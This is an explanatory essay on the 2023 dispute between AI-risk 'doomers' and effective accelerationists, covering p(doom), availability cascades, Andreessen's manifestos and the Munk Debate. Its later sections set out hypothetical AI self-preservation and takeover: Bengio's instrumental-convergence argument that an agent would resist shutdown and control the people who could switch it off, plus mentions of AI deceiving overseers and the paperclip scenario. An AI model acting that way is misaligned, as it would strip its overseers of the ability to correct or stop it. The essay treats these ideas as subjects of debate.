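# Doomers and accelerationists: the 2023 split over AI risk and its effect on stated probabilities

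## What alarm did the accelerationists answer in 2023, and what is a counter-cascade?

In 2023 a dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity moved from research laboratories and specialist forums into newspapers and legislatures. Some people thought a catastrophe was likely enough, or near enough, to justify slowing AI down, and their opponents called them doomers. The most confident opponents, the accelerationists, argued that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does harm. Many of them belonged to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in May 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought their case to a wide readership with two manifestos in 2023.

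Much of the quarrel was about a single number, p(doom). By the end of the year, listeners could also infer something about a person's allegiances from the number they gave, which raises the question of whether allegiance was influencing the number.

### What p(doom) measures

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It started as shorthand among AI researchers and on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. The notation looks exact. In probability theory P(A) is the probability of an event A, and A has a definition. "Doom" never got one: speakers differ on whether everyone has to die, on the time limit, and on whether the figure already assumes that somebody builds very powerful AI.

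In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), published estimates that showed how much the probability depends on the wording of the question. He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down both figures. The 20% consists of 11 points for deaths in an AI takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% consists of 22 points for an AI takeover, including takeovers that most people survive, the same 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other ways of ruining the future.

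Two people can both say "20%" and mean different things. If one means the chance that most people die, she may agree with Christiano on every point and also put the chance of irreversible ruin near 50%. If the other means the chance of any irreversible ruin, his estimate is less than half of Christiano's. One person's number can also change while the definition stays the same. Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence.

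People worried about AI already disagreed widely about the risk before Andreessen published either of his manifestos. In March 2023, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (SSC Podcast, 2023) collected their estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, the average person working on alignment about 30%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, more than 90%. Christiano was listed at 10–20%, a month before he published the 46%. Alexander noted that one entry, 50% from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, answered a "somewhat related question", so differences in wording probably explain some of the spread.

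### The alarm, November 2022 to May 2023

Six events make up the public alarm.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable language model.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
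- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that a pause was too little, that everyone on Earth would probably die if the work went on, and that governments should shut it down.
- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made public his resignation from Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, over the signatures of Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

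A run of statements like this can arise in two ways. Many people may see the same new product and become alarmed independently, or each may become alarmed partly because the others have.

### How an availability cascade works

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a theory that supports the second possibility. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), they try to explain why Americans panicked over some small hazards while ignoring much larger ones. They start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. When somebody voices a fear in public, those who hear it can call the danger to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible to them. Some of them repeat it, which makes the fear even easier to recall for the next group. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability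 cascade, "a self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation".

People join a cascade for two reasons, and the theory depends on distinguishing them. The first is informational. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a waste dump and five acquaintances. Ames signals that he thinks the dump is dangerous. Barr has reservations but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but he starts to take it seriously because two people already believe it. Douglas sees three believers and agrees without further thought, and Entin concludes that his friends can't all be wrong. Nobody has lied or behaved stupidly, since people who know little about a subject do well to learn from others, but all five beliefs now depend on what Ames knew, which may have been nothing.

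The other motive is reputational. A person who doubts the claim endorses it anyway, or keeps quiet, because doubt would look callous or foolish. Kuran calls this preference falsification when people misstate what they want, and knowledge falsification when they misstate what they think is true. The two motives reinforce each other. A newcomer who hears only alarmed voices cannot tell that one of them is insincere, and so takes a feigned belief as real evidence. Each sceptic who drops out of the conversation also makes the remaining sceptics look odder.

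For a cascade to form, most people must lack reliable information of their own, and they must differ in how readily they yield to others, since identical people would all change their minds at once. Extinction by AI meets the first condition unusually well because nobody has observed it and few people can check the technical arguments. The resulting consensus may be widespread but fragile. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a small shock can expose hidden doubts and reverse public opinion. They give the example of second-hand smoke, where people who complained once risked rebuke, but within 25 years the smokers did. In a later essay, *Preference Falsification*, Sunstein (2025) gives this gap between private belief and public speech as one reason large social movements are hard to anticipate.

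Cascades often have promoters, called availability entrepreneurs, who understand the process at least roughly and try to start it by fixing attention on a chosen problem. The leading example in the 1999 article is Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State with a neighbourhood at its edge. She went door to door with a petition, and her group later decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. The episode helped to produce a federal clean-up law with $1.6 billion in funding, although by Kuran and Sunstein's account later studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. The term does not imply cynicism. Many availability entrepreneurs, perhaps most, believe what they say, partly because everyone else in their circles believes it. By this definition, Andreessen and the organisers of the pause letter and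 the extinction statement were all availability entrepreneurs.

The 2023 alarm looks partly like a cascade. Yudkowsky wrote his article as a reply to the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety said its statement was meant to make severe worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Those aims come close to describing the reputational and informational motives that drive a cascade. Hinton fits less well, because he attributed his change of mind to what he had seen the models do. Most likely, a real jump in capability frightened some well-informed people independently, and their statements then made it easier for others to follow.

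### Rival campaigns, and where the counter-cascade comes in

Kuran and Sunstein write that groups that would pay for a proposed safety measure "respond in kind" to campaigns for it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, environmental organisations publicised the disaster to win stricter safeguards, while companies facing the cost could point to earlier false alarms and to the greener side of their business. Both sides of the American argument over punitive damages likewise had outrageous cases to cite. Kuran and Sunstein think a side with less money or fewer votes can still win if it times its campaign well and the responses of ordinary people then multiply its advantage.

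These are rival campaigns, though, and a campaign is only an attempt to start a cascade. The article's closest example of a counter-cascade is its discussion of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling on abortion. Defending the ruling hurt a person's reputation in some legal circles, while challenging it did so in others. Members of each camp took their view largely from fellow members. Kuran and Sunstein call this "concurrent and competing local availability cascades" and do not use the term "counter-cascade".

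It also makes a stronger claim than theirs. A counter-cascade is a self-reinforcing spread of the opposite belief that the first cascade sets off or enlarges, whereas the two camps over *Roe* could have formed without either provoking the other. The article gives no single account of how such provocation works, so one has to be assembled from its scattered remarks. A successful alarm brings the subject to everyone's attention, including people inclined to reject the alarm. Listeners who distrust the source may take its statements as a reason to believe the reverse. Some people experience public disapproval as a reward, especially if a dissident group offers them approval or even leadership in return. One open dissenter can also free others to disagree. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, subjects often gave plainly wrong answers about the length of lines when everybody else in the room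 did so, but seldom did once a single person dissented. Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but whether they combined in 2023 has to be established from the record.

### What to look for

If a counter-cascade took place, opposing statements should cluster in the months after the alarm. Those with least to lose (the pseudonymous, the rich, people whose friends already agreed) should speak first, and more exposed people should follow as the risk of speaking falls. Later speakers should quote earlier ones, borrow their slogans or say that someone else's example persuaded them to speak. A person who kept doubts about AI doom private in April 2023 should find it easier to publish them in November. Where people changed what they said mainly for reputational reasons, anonymous surveys should show less change than public statements do.

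Timing alone would be weak evidence of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein exclude the case in which millions of people react to one event simultaneously and independently. If each critic had tried GPT-4 and found it unthreatening, their statements would cluster in time just as closely without a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein also allow for self-selection, where people join the camp that matches opinions they already hold, so the camp grows without anyone changing their mind. A campaign run from one office could also produce a burst of similar articles. The test in that case is whether people outside the campaign took up the message and passed it on.

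Other findings would count more directly against this reading. One is that the critics had made the same arguments just as forcefully before anyone was alarmed, and 2023 only brought them press coverage. This is a problem for e/acc in particular, because the movement is six months older than ChatGPT, so the alarm could have enlarged it but not started it. Another is that technologists who scoffed at extinction in the spring of 2023 lost no standing among colleagues, in which case there was no penalty for a counter-cascade to reduce. Even a good fit would leave room for doubt, because, as *MeToo Revolutionary Cascade* remarks of revolutions and social movements, "History is only run once", and nobody can observe a 2023 in which the pause letter never appeared.

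None of this shows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Kuran and Sunstein chose examples in which they thought the fear was exaggerated, but they also count the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade and say that availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They describe the opposite failure too, in which a serious danger goes unaddressed because people who mention it are treated as fanatics. LessWrong's *Information Cascades*, an entry on the forum where many of the worried argued their case, acknowledges that individually rational updating can still leave a community with an opinion that need not reflect reality. A cascade does make the number of people who hold a view weaker evidence for it, because a hundred signatures from people who relied on one another amount to fewer than a hundred independent judgments. The same discount applies to a hundred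 accelerationists. On the accelerationist side, Andreessen, writing as pmarca in *Availability Cascades*, also accepts that neither the presence nor the absence of a cascade shows whether its topic matters.

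## What did the accelerationists argue, and where did they come from?

Four authors writing under pseudonyms launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, before the alarm over AI risk that it became known for opposing. Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that one of them, who called himself Beff Jezos after the founder of Amazon, introduced the movement on Twitter in grand terms and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. EA donors had paid for much of the research on AI risk.

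### How the movement grew

The founders described the movement's origins in March 2023, in a Twitter Space (a live audio discussion) with Andreessen. According to the rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos and another founder, bayeslord, used to talk at three or four in the morning to audiences of five to perhaps twenty people. They bonded over making fun of effective altruists, AI safety and "hall monitors", meaning people who wanted to control everyone else. Effective altruism was popular, so they decided to troll it, and a user called Zesty supplied the name.

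bayeslord also gave a more serious motive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a paper on the possibility that some future invention would let a few people destroy civilisation, and bayeslord read it as a recommendation for world government and universal surveillance. In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of EA's largest donors, was gaining political influence, and bayeslord began to fear that somebody might try it. So e/acc was a reaction to an alarm, though an earlier and much smaller one than the alarm of 2023.

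The movement kept the same opponents after its launch. Two months in, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) were already answering "AGI alarmists" and complaining about "anti-AGI factions of EA" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The movement therefore had these opponents before ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared.

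Andreessen was also on its side before the pause letter. The March Space took place before GPT-4 came out, while the weights of Meta's LLaMA model (its learned numbers) were leaking onto the internet. He told the founders he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist, but he was "an un-ironic accelerationist". By this he meant that he wanted to speed capitalism up because he thought it worked, unlike earlier accelerationists on the left and the right, who had wanted to speed it up to the point of breakdown. He also blamed fifty years of slow growth for much of what was wrong with politics, and Jezos told him he had it exactly right.

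In 2023 the movement grew and attracted more prominent people. Andreessen, Garry Tan (the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator) and several company founders took it up, and some added "e/acc" to their display names. The article *Can Humanity Survive AI* dates its viral spread to that summer. Rival tags multiplied, and Studio Dirt quoted a Twitter user who called them "pronouns for tech people". Relations between e/accs and effective altruists were friendlier offline, at least in March, when Jezos said that they went to the same parties and had interesting conversations.

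*Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), published in Forbes on 1 December, revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at X, Google's lab for long-shot projects, before founding Extropic, a computing hardware start-up. Baker-White counted several dozen well-known Silicon Valley figures who had begun to align themselves with e/acc. *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, by the investor Lonsdale, describes e/acc as Verdon's "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. Kevin Roose's profile in the New York Times followed on 10 December.

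Andreessen's own explanation is better evidence than the dates of whether the alarm caused this growth. He wrote his June essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). He gave that reason to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, where he said he had also become more vocal because some of the people giving the warnings had helped to invent the technology. The alarm therefore provoked him directly, although he already agreed with e/acc.

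Some influence also ran in the other direction. In a Space that March, the musician Grimes told the founders, "You are freaking people out", and warned that their tone was driving nonprofits to agitate for regulation.

### The argument of the *Notes*

Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* lists loosely connected points, but most of them belong to a four-step argument.

The first step is physics. Jezos and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. They derive it from a theorem associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In one form, the theorem compares the chance that a process takes up an amount of work W with the chance that the reversed process gives the same amount back:

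P(forward, W) / P(reverse, −W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔF is the change in free energy, the energy available to do work. W − ΔF is the work wasted. The odds of a process running backwards fall exponentially as it wastes more work. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On their account, life spreads because more living things use up free energy faster, and intelligence develops because it helps them find more of it.

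The theorem is sound, but it supports less than Jezos and bayeslord claim. It compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank one future against another. Burning down a library releases a great deal of energy and is practically impossible to undo, but that doesn't show that the universe favors ash over books. To get from irreversibility to a preference for intelligence, they would need further assumptions about how good arrangements of matter arise and persist, which they don't supply.

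They then turn to economics, arguing that states and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and that a market directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence. This idea comes from Nick Land, the British philosopher whose early writing on accelerationism they credit. In the March Space, Andreessen summarised Land's view as the claim that science and financial markets had been building crude AI "the hard way" for three centuries. Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, both mentioned Land's darker claim that capitalism has goals of its own and may not run for humanity's benefit. E/acc asserts instead that it is good for humanity.

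The third step, the case against central control, is the most substantial part of the *Notes*. It relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which can be illustrated with a market containing several kinds of firm. Kind i has a market share pᵢ and grows at rate rᵢ, and the average growth rate is r̄. Faster growers gain share, so pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The average then changes at the rate Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)rᵢ, which equals the variance of the growth rates. Suppose half the market grows at 10% a year and half doesn't grow. The average is 5% and rises at first by 0.25 percentage points a year. If every firm grows at 5%, the average is the same but never rises.

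On this view, regulation removes the variety that progress depends on. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a mistake at the top spreads everywhere. In the Space, Jezos gave the example of COVID, and said that the American states tried different policies and could learn from one another, while China committed early to a single policy.

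This is a good argument for most technologies, but it depends on one participant's failure leaving the others standing. Fisher's average rises because the slow growers shrink while everybody else carries on. Doomers say that a sufficiently powerful AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody to carry on, so more experiments mean more chances of that outcome. Jezos half conceded the point in the Space. More variance has "more potential for downside, sure", he said, but also more potential for upside. An investor can reason that way about start-ups because she can lose only her stake and can hold a hundred of them, but nobody can spread the risk from AI across a hundred planets.

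In the last step of their argument, Jezos and bayeslord give up any special loyalty to biological life. They write that consciousness will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to spread to the stars, and that insisting on the human form will come to look like believing that the sun goes round the Earth. Not everyone in e/acc shares this view, and they attribute it only to "parts" of the movement, including Jezos. But the founders repeated it in public, and the encyclopedia entry *Effective accelerationism* quotes their hope of "creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms".

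This means two people could agree on how likely an outcome is and still report very different values of p(doom). Suppose machines replace humanity within two centuries and go on to spread intelligence across the galaxy. Yudkowsky would call that doom unless people had chosen it and the machines cared about the right things, but a post-humanist might call it a success.

### From what the universe favours to what people should do

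Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". Critics call this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. A reader who commented below the *Notes* made the same objection by imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the physical process, but that gives him no reason to withhold treatment. Similarly, even if physics favours intelligence that consumes ever more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone should help bring it about.

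Defenders have two answers. The first is that resistance is futile. bayeslord said in the Space that acceleration is built into the way the universe operates, and the *Notes* predict that higher intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". This doesn't justify the inference, since death is inevitable too and we still fund hospitals. And if nobody can stop acceleration, the movement has no reason to fight "decels" (its derogatory word for anyone who wants to slow AI down). A defender can reply that physics fixes the direction and people affect only the speed, but he then needs a reason beyond physics to think faster is better.

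The other answer is much stronger and doesn't rely on the will of the universe. A civilisation that tries to stay as it is will eventually meet a shock it can't adapt to, such as a plague, an asteroid or a more energetic rival, so anyone who wants people to survive and flourish has a reason to want growth. Jezos and bayeslord also make this argument when they call a "static equilibrium" a recipe for catastrophic failure. It contains no fallacy, because its value judgment is explicit and nearly everyone accepts it. However, it treats speed as a means to survival, so it supports acceleration only where acceleration makes survival more likely, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

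The founders were more moderate than their physics-based arguments suggested. The New Atlantis reports that both repeatedly told followers they supported work on alignment, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". They opposed letting fear direct the technology.

### *Why AI Will Save the World*

Andreessen makes his case without this cosmology in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He published it on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He writes that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, and that developing AI is a moral obligation because it adds to human intelligence. He discusses five fears: that AI will kill us, ruin society with harmful output, take our jobs, worsen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. He accepts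 the fifth but thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He says the greatest risk is that China achieves dominance in AI and the West does not.

Andreessen explains the alarm as a moral panic, a "social contagion" of the kind that greeted electric light, cars and radio. He points to Pessimists Archive, which collects such episodes. The comparison shows that people often fear new technology for bad reasons, but it can't show how often, because a collection of false alarms leaves out the true ones, such as early warnings about asbestos or leaded petrol. No archive could include an invention that wiped out humanity, so we would find none on record whether or not such inventions are possible. Andreessen admits that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he objects that the panic then makes the concern harder to deal with.

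Andreessen next argues that some supporters of AI regulation stand to gain from it. He borrows a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that two groups had supported bans on selling alcohol: Baptists, who sincerely thought drink was evil, and bootleggers, who made money selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He argues that the Baptists' moral case helps the bootleggers get those rules. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians sold as a remedy for banks that were "too big to fail" and which, he says, left the same banks bigger than before.

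Andreessen's bootlegger argument is a strong warning about regulation. The heads of the leading AI companies did sign the extinction statement, and a licensing system might well have protected them from smaller competitors. But whether they would profit from regulation has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Andreessen acknowledges this, writing that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and goes on to discuss the arguments.

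But he also wants to count paid safety researchers as probable bootleggers whose statements we should discount. One problem is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, when AI safety barely existed as a paid profession. Another is that the rule would also apply to Andreessen. He ends the essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back as many AI builders as it can, and regulation would cost those builders money. Thompson opened their interview by saying that he usually avoided venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments.

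#### The category error

Andreessen's main claim about extinction is that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals because it isn't alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

The usual reply is that an AI could be dangerous without being alive or feeling desires. Unlike a toaster, a chess program selects actions. It isn't alive and feels no desire to win, but it picks the moves that lead to your defeat, and "it is trying to win" is the most useful description of what it does. The worry about advanced AI is that a system that selects actions this effectively in the real world might have a goal its makers did not intend.

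Andreessen gave Thompson a better version of the argument. He said that four billion years of evolution by conflict have wired living things to fight, while a machine has only what we design into it, and that doomers wrongly assume it will behave as if it had evolved. This is a reasonable point against anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings a lust for power, a view that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also rejected. Thompson then asked about accidents and raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. It assumes orthogonality, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

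Andreessen thought the paperclip scenario was incoherent because a system clever enough to outwit every human safeguard would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. Thompson asked whether Andreessen was making an orthogonality argument too, since he expected a machine with superhuman intelligence and no drive to dominate. Andreessen compared the doomers' thesis to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, then said that current chatbots already disprove the thesis because they are good at moral reasoning.

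That doesn't answer Thompson. Many people can argue well about ethics without letting it govern their conduct. And if intelligence did push a mind towards particular goals, Andreessen could no longer assume that a superintelligent tool would remain a tool. His position is strongest if orthogonality is true and designers reliably choose the goals. Whether they can is an open engineering question, and accelerationists were not united on it. In the March Space, with Andreessen taking part, Masad had said that neural networks work because nobody wrote their weights by hand, and that we can't control them, which he thought was amazing.

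#### The falsifiability challenge

Andreessen also calls the doomers' position unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He says the only answer he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This criticism was fair in mid-2023. Many people gave a p(doom) without saying what observation would lower it, and Christiano had admitted that his own figure moved without new evidence. The criticism still applies to any doomer who won't name a test of their claims, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, but the claim that AI could cause it rests on smaller claims that experiments can check, such as whether training can produce systems that deceive their overseers or resist being switched off.

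When Stratechery's Thompson asked what result would change Andreessen's mind, he pointed to existing systems and asked whether they were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of Earth. Thompson mentioned his own strange conversations with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft had released in its Bing search engine that February, and Andreessen laughed. Andreessen's test is a real one, but it could prove him wrong only after the catastrophe had begun. It also covers only the systems of 2023, while the disputed claim was about more capable successors. His own forecast that AI will save the world meets the standard he applies to his opponents no better than their forecasts do.

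#### The cult

Finally, he says that AI risk has become a cult, with wealthy donors (including Bankman-Fried, until his fraud came to light) and a belief in a coming apocalypse. He quotes a definition of millenarianism, the expectation that a sudden upheaval will transform society and reward the faithful, and inserts AI into it. He warns that such cults can end in violence.

That last fear seems to have been personal. In the Space he recalled that he was a young and visible technologist when Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was posting bombs to people like him, and said that he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that someone who truly believes the world is about to end will do anything. The evidence in his essay is weak, however. The airstrikes on data centres that he cites come from Yudkowsky's TIME article, which proposed that governments use them to enforce an international ban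 and did not call on private individuals to attack anyone.

The cult charge has a serious point, since people who mostly talk to one another can talk themselves into extreme views. But it applies to both sides, and accelerationists also used religious language. In the *Notes*, e/acc is about "having faith" in a process that leads to a technocapital singularity, and Andreessen published a list of patron saints four months after the charge.

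### *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the lives-lost argument

A second and more sweeping essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared in October 2023. It declares that growth is the source of everything good, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to organise technology. Its closing list of saints begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. The manifesto endorses accelerationism by name and borrows Land's "techno-capital machine", but it departs from the *Notes* on the question that matters most for extinction. Andreessen insists that the machine serves us and that people will always be "the masters of technology", and he wants a human population of 50 billion or more.

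In the best-known passage of his manifesto, on AI and medicine, Marc Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from common causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of AI will cost lives. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline was *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, but his sentence condemns deceleration from any cause, not only regulation.

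"Murder" is the wrong word, because a regulator who delays a product doesn't intend anyone's death, but the underlying point holds. If a year's delay means that a treatment arrives a year late, some people die who would have lived, and their deaths matter just as much even though the people are hard to identify. Supporters of a pause need to account for those deaths.

The strongest reply is that the argument counts the deaths on only one side. Let N be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, p its probability if nobody slows down, and f the fraction of that probability which a delay would remove. Let L be the number of lives AI would save each year and T the length of the delay in years. A delay saves lives on average when

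p × f × N > L × T

The numbers below are invented for illustration, except N, which is roughly the world's population of 8 billion. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year and a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth.

| p(doom) without a pause | p(doom) after a pause | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 80 million | 10 million |
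| 1.25% | 1.125% | 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.8 million | 10 million |

If p(doom) is 10%, the pause prevents eight times as many deaths as it causes, while at 0.1% it causes more than twelve times as many as it prevents. The break-even point is 1.25%, so under these assumptions anyone who accepts the lives-lost argument must think p(doom) is lower than that. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the break-even point would rise only to 7.5%. Andreessen's hope for 50 billion people strengthens the case for a pause, because extinction would also prevent all of those lives.

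An accelerationist has two better arguments than a higher L. The first is that f is close to zero, or even negative, because a Western pause would hand the lead to China and leave the world no safer. If f is zero, no value of p justifies a delay. The second is that T would be longer than one year. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it, for stopping the spread of nuclear power, and that "pause" has lasted for decades. A ten-year delay that bought no more safety than a one-year delay would raise the break-even point from 1.25% to 12.5%. These are serious arguments about policy, and a person with a fairly high p(doom) could accept them. But the manifesto doesn't estimate p, f or T, so its accusation of murder assumes, without showing, that a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

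Andreessen then describes his enemies, who he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He claims that a "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under various names, listing "existential risk" first, then sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and several more. He writes that people who hold these ideas are "captured" and suffer from a resentment that distorts their values.

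The list groups people who had little in common. Someone who worries about extinction may have no view on corporate sustainability reports, and many specialists in tech ethics thought that talk of extinction was a distraction. Andreessen had already begun to merge these groups in June, when he applied the word "doomer" to people who feared misinformation or losing their jobs. Readers who took the list as a guide would see an opinion about AI extinction as part of a general attitude to technology, business and government. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, soon showed that someone could share much of Andreessen's optimism but make an exception for AI.

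Andreessen denies that techno-optimism is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in a Fortune article, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Thompson had raised a similar objection with Andreessen in June. Andreessen said he believed in small steps and human fallibility, and accused the doomers of expecting the whole world to change at once, yet he seemed to expect sweeping change himself as long as it was good. He answered that the benefits would arrive gradually. If so, the dangers might arrive gradually too. That is a respectable position, but it gives people a reason to watch each step and doesn't justify calling those who do so enemies. Andreessen's firm has not disowned any of the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen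 and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

### Did Verdon or Andreessen ever state a p(doom)?

Neither of Andreessen's essays gives a probability of AI catastrophe. Published lists of p(doom) estimates put his at 0% and cite a March 2024 magazine article as the source. In 2023 he dismissed the risk as a "category error" and a "superstitious handwave", and in the manifesto he calls his opponents' fears "unwarranted".

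Calling a claim a category error means that it makes no sense, which is different from saying that it makes sense and won't happen. Translating his view as zero is natural but loses this distinction. His dismissal also covers only the case in which AI itself turns on humanity. He accepts that terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, and mentions bioweapons. If p(doom) includes deaths from AI-assisted war or terrorism, as Christiano's 20% did, he could give a figure above zero without contradicting either essay.

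Verdon's p(doom) is less clear. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from the weeks after Forbes named him, has a chapter on p(doom), but the lists that give Andreessen a zero don't include Verdon. He had conceded in the March Space that more variance means more downside, without saying how much. Any number he gave could be compared with Yudkowsky's only if he also said whether a future of thriving machines and no biological humans counts as doom.

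## What did the scientific skeptics argue, and were they accelerationists?

Several well-known scientists also thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction, and most of them did not get that view from e/acc. Some had held it for years before the alarm of 2023 gave them a much larger audience. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated existential risk with the AI researcher Stuart Russell in February 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

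### The Munk Debate

At a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Mitchell and Yann LeCun opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended it. LeCun and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, and Tegmark heads the institute that published the pause letter. The moderator interviewed all four beforehand, and Griffiths (2023) published the conversations.

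LeCun mainly argued that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He said nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with limited systems that they could switch off, improve them gradually, and not build any system they couldn't make safe. He pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which people abandoned as too dangerous.

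Like Andreessen, he thought the wish to dominate came from evolution, not intelligence. He said humans, baboons and chimpanzees have it because they are hierarchical social species, while orangutans lack it. He also said we would build machines to be subservient.

Bengio replied that even without a drive to dominate, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because otherwise it can't achieve the goal. That gives it a reason to control its surroundings, including the people who might switch it off. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. LeCun's orangutan example doesn't answer this argument, since an animal with no interest in ruling others will still resist being killed.

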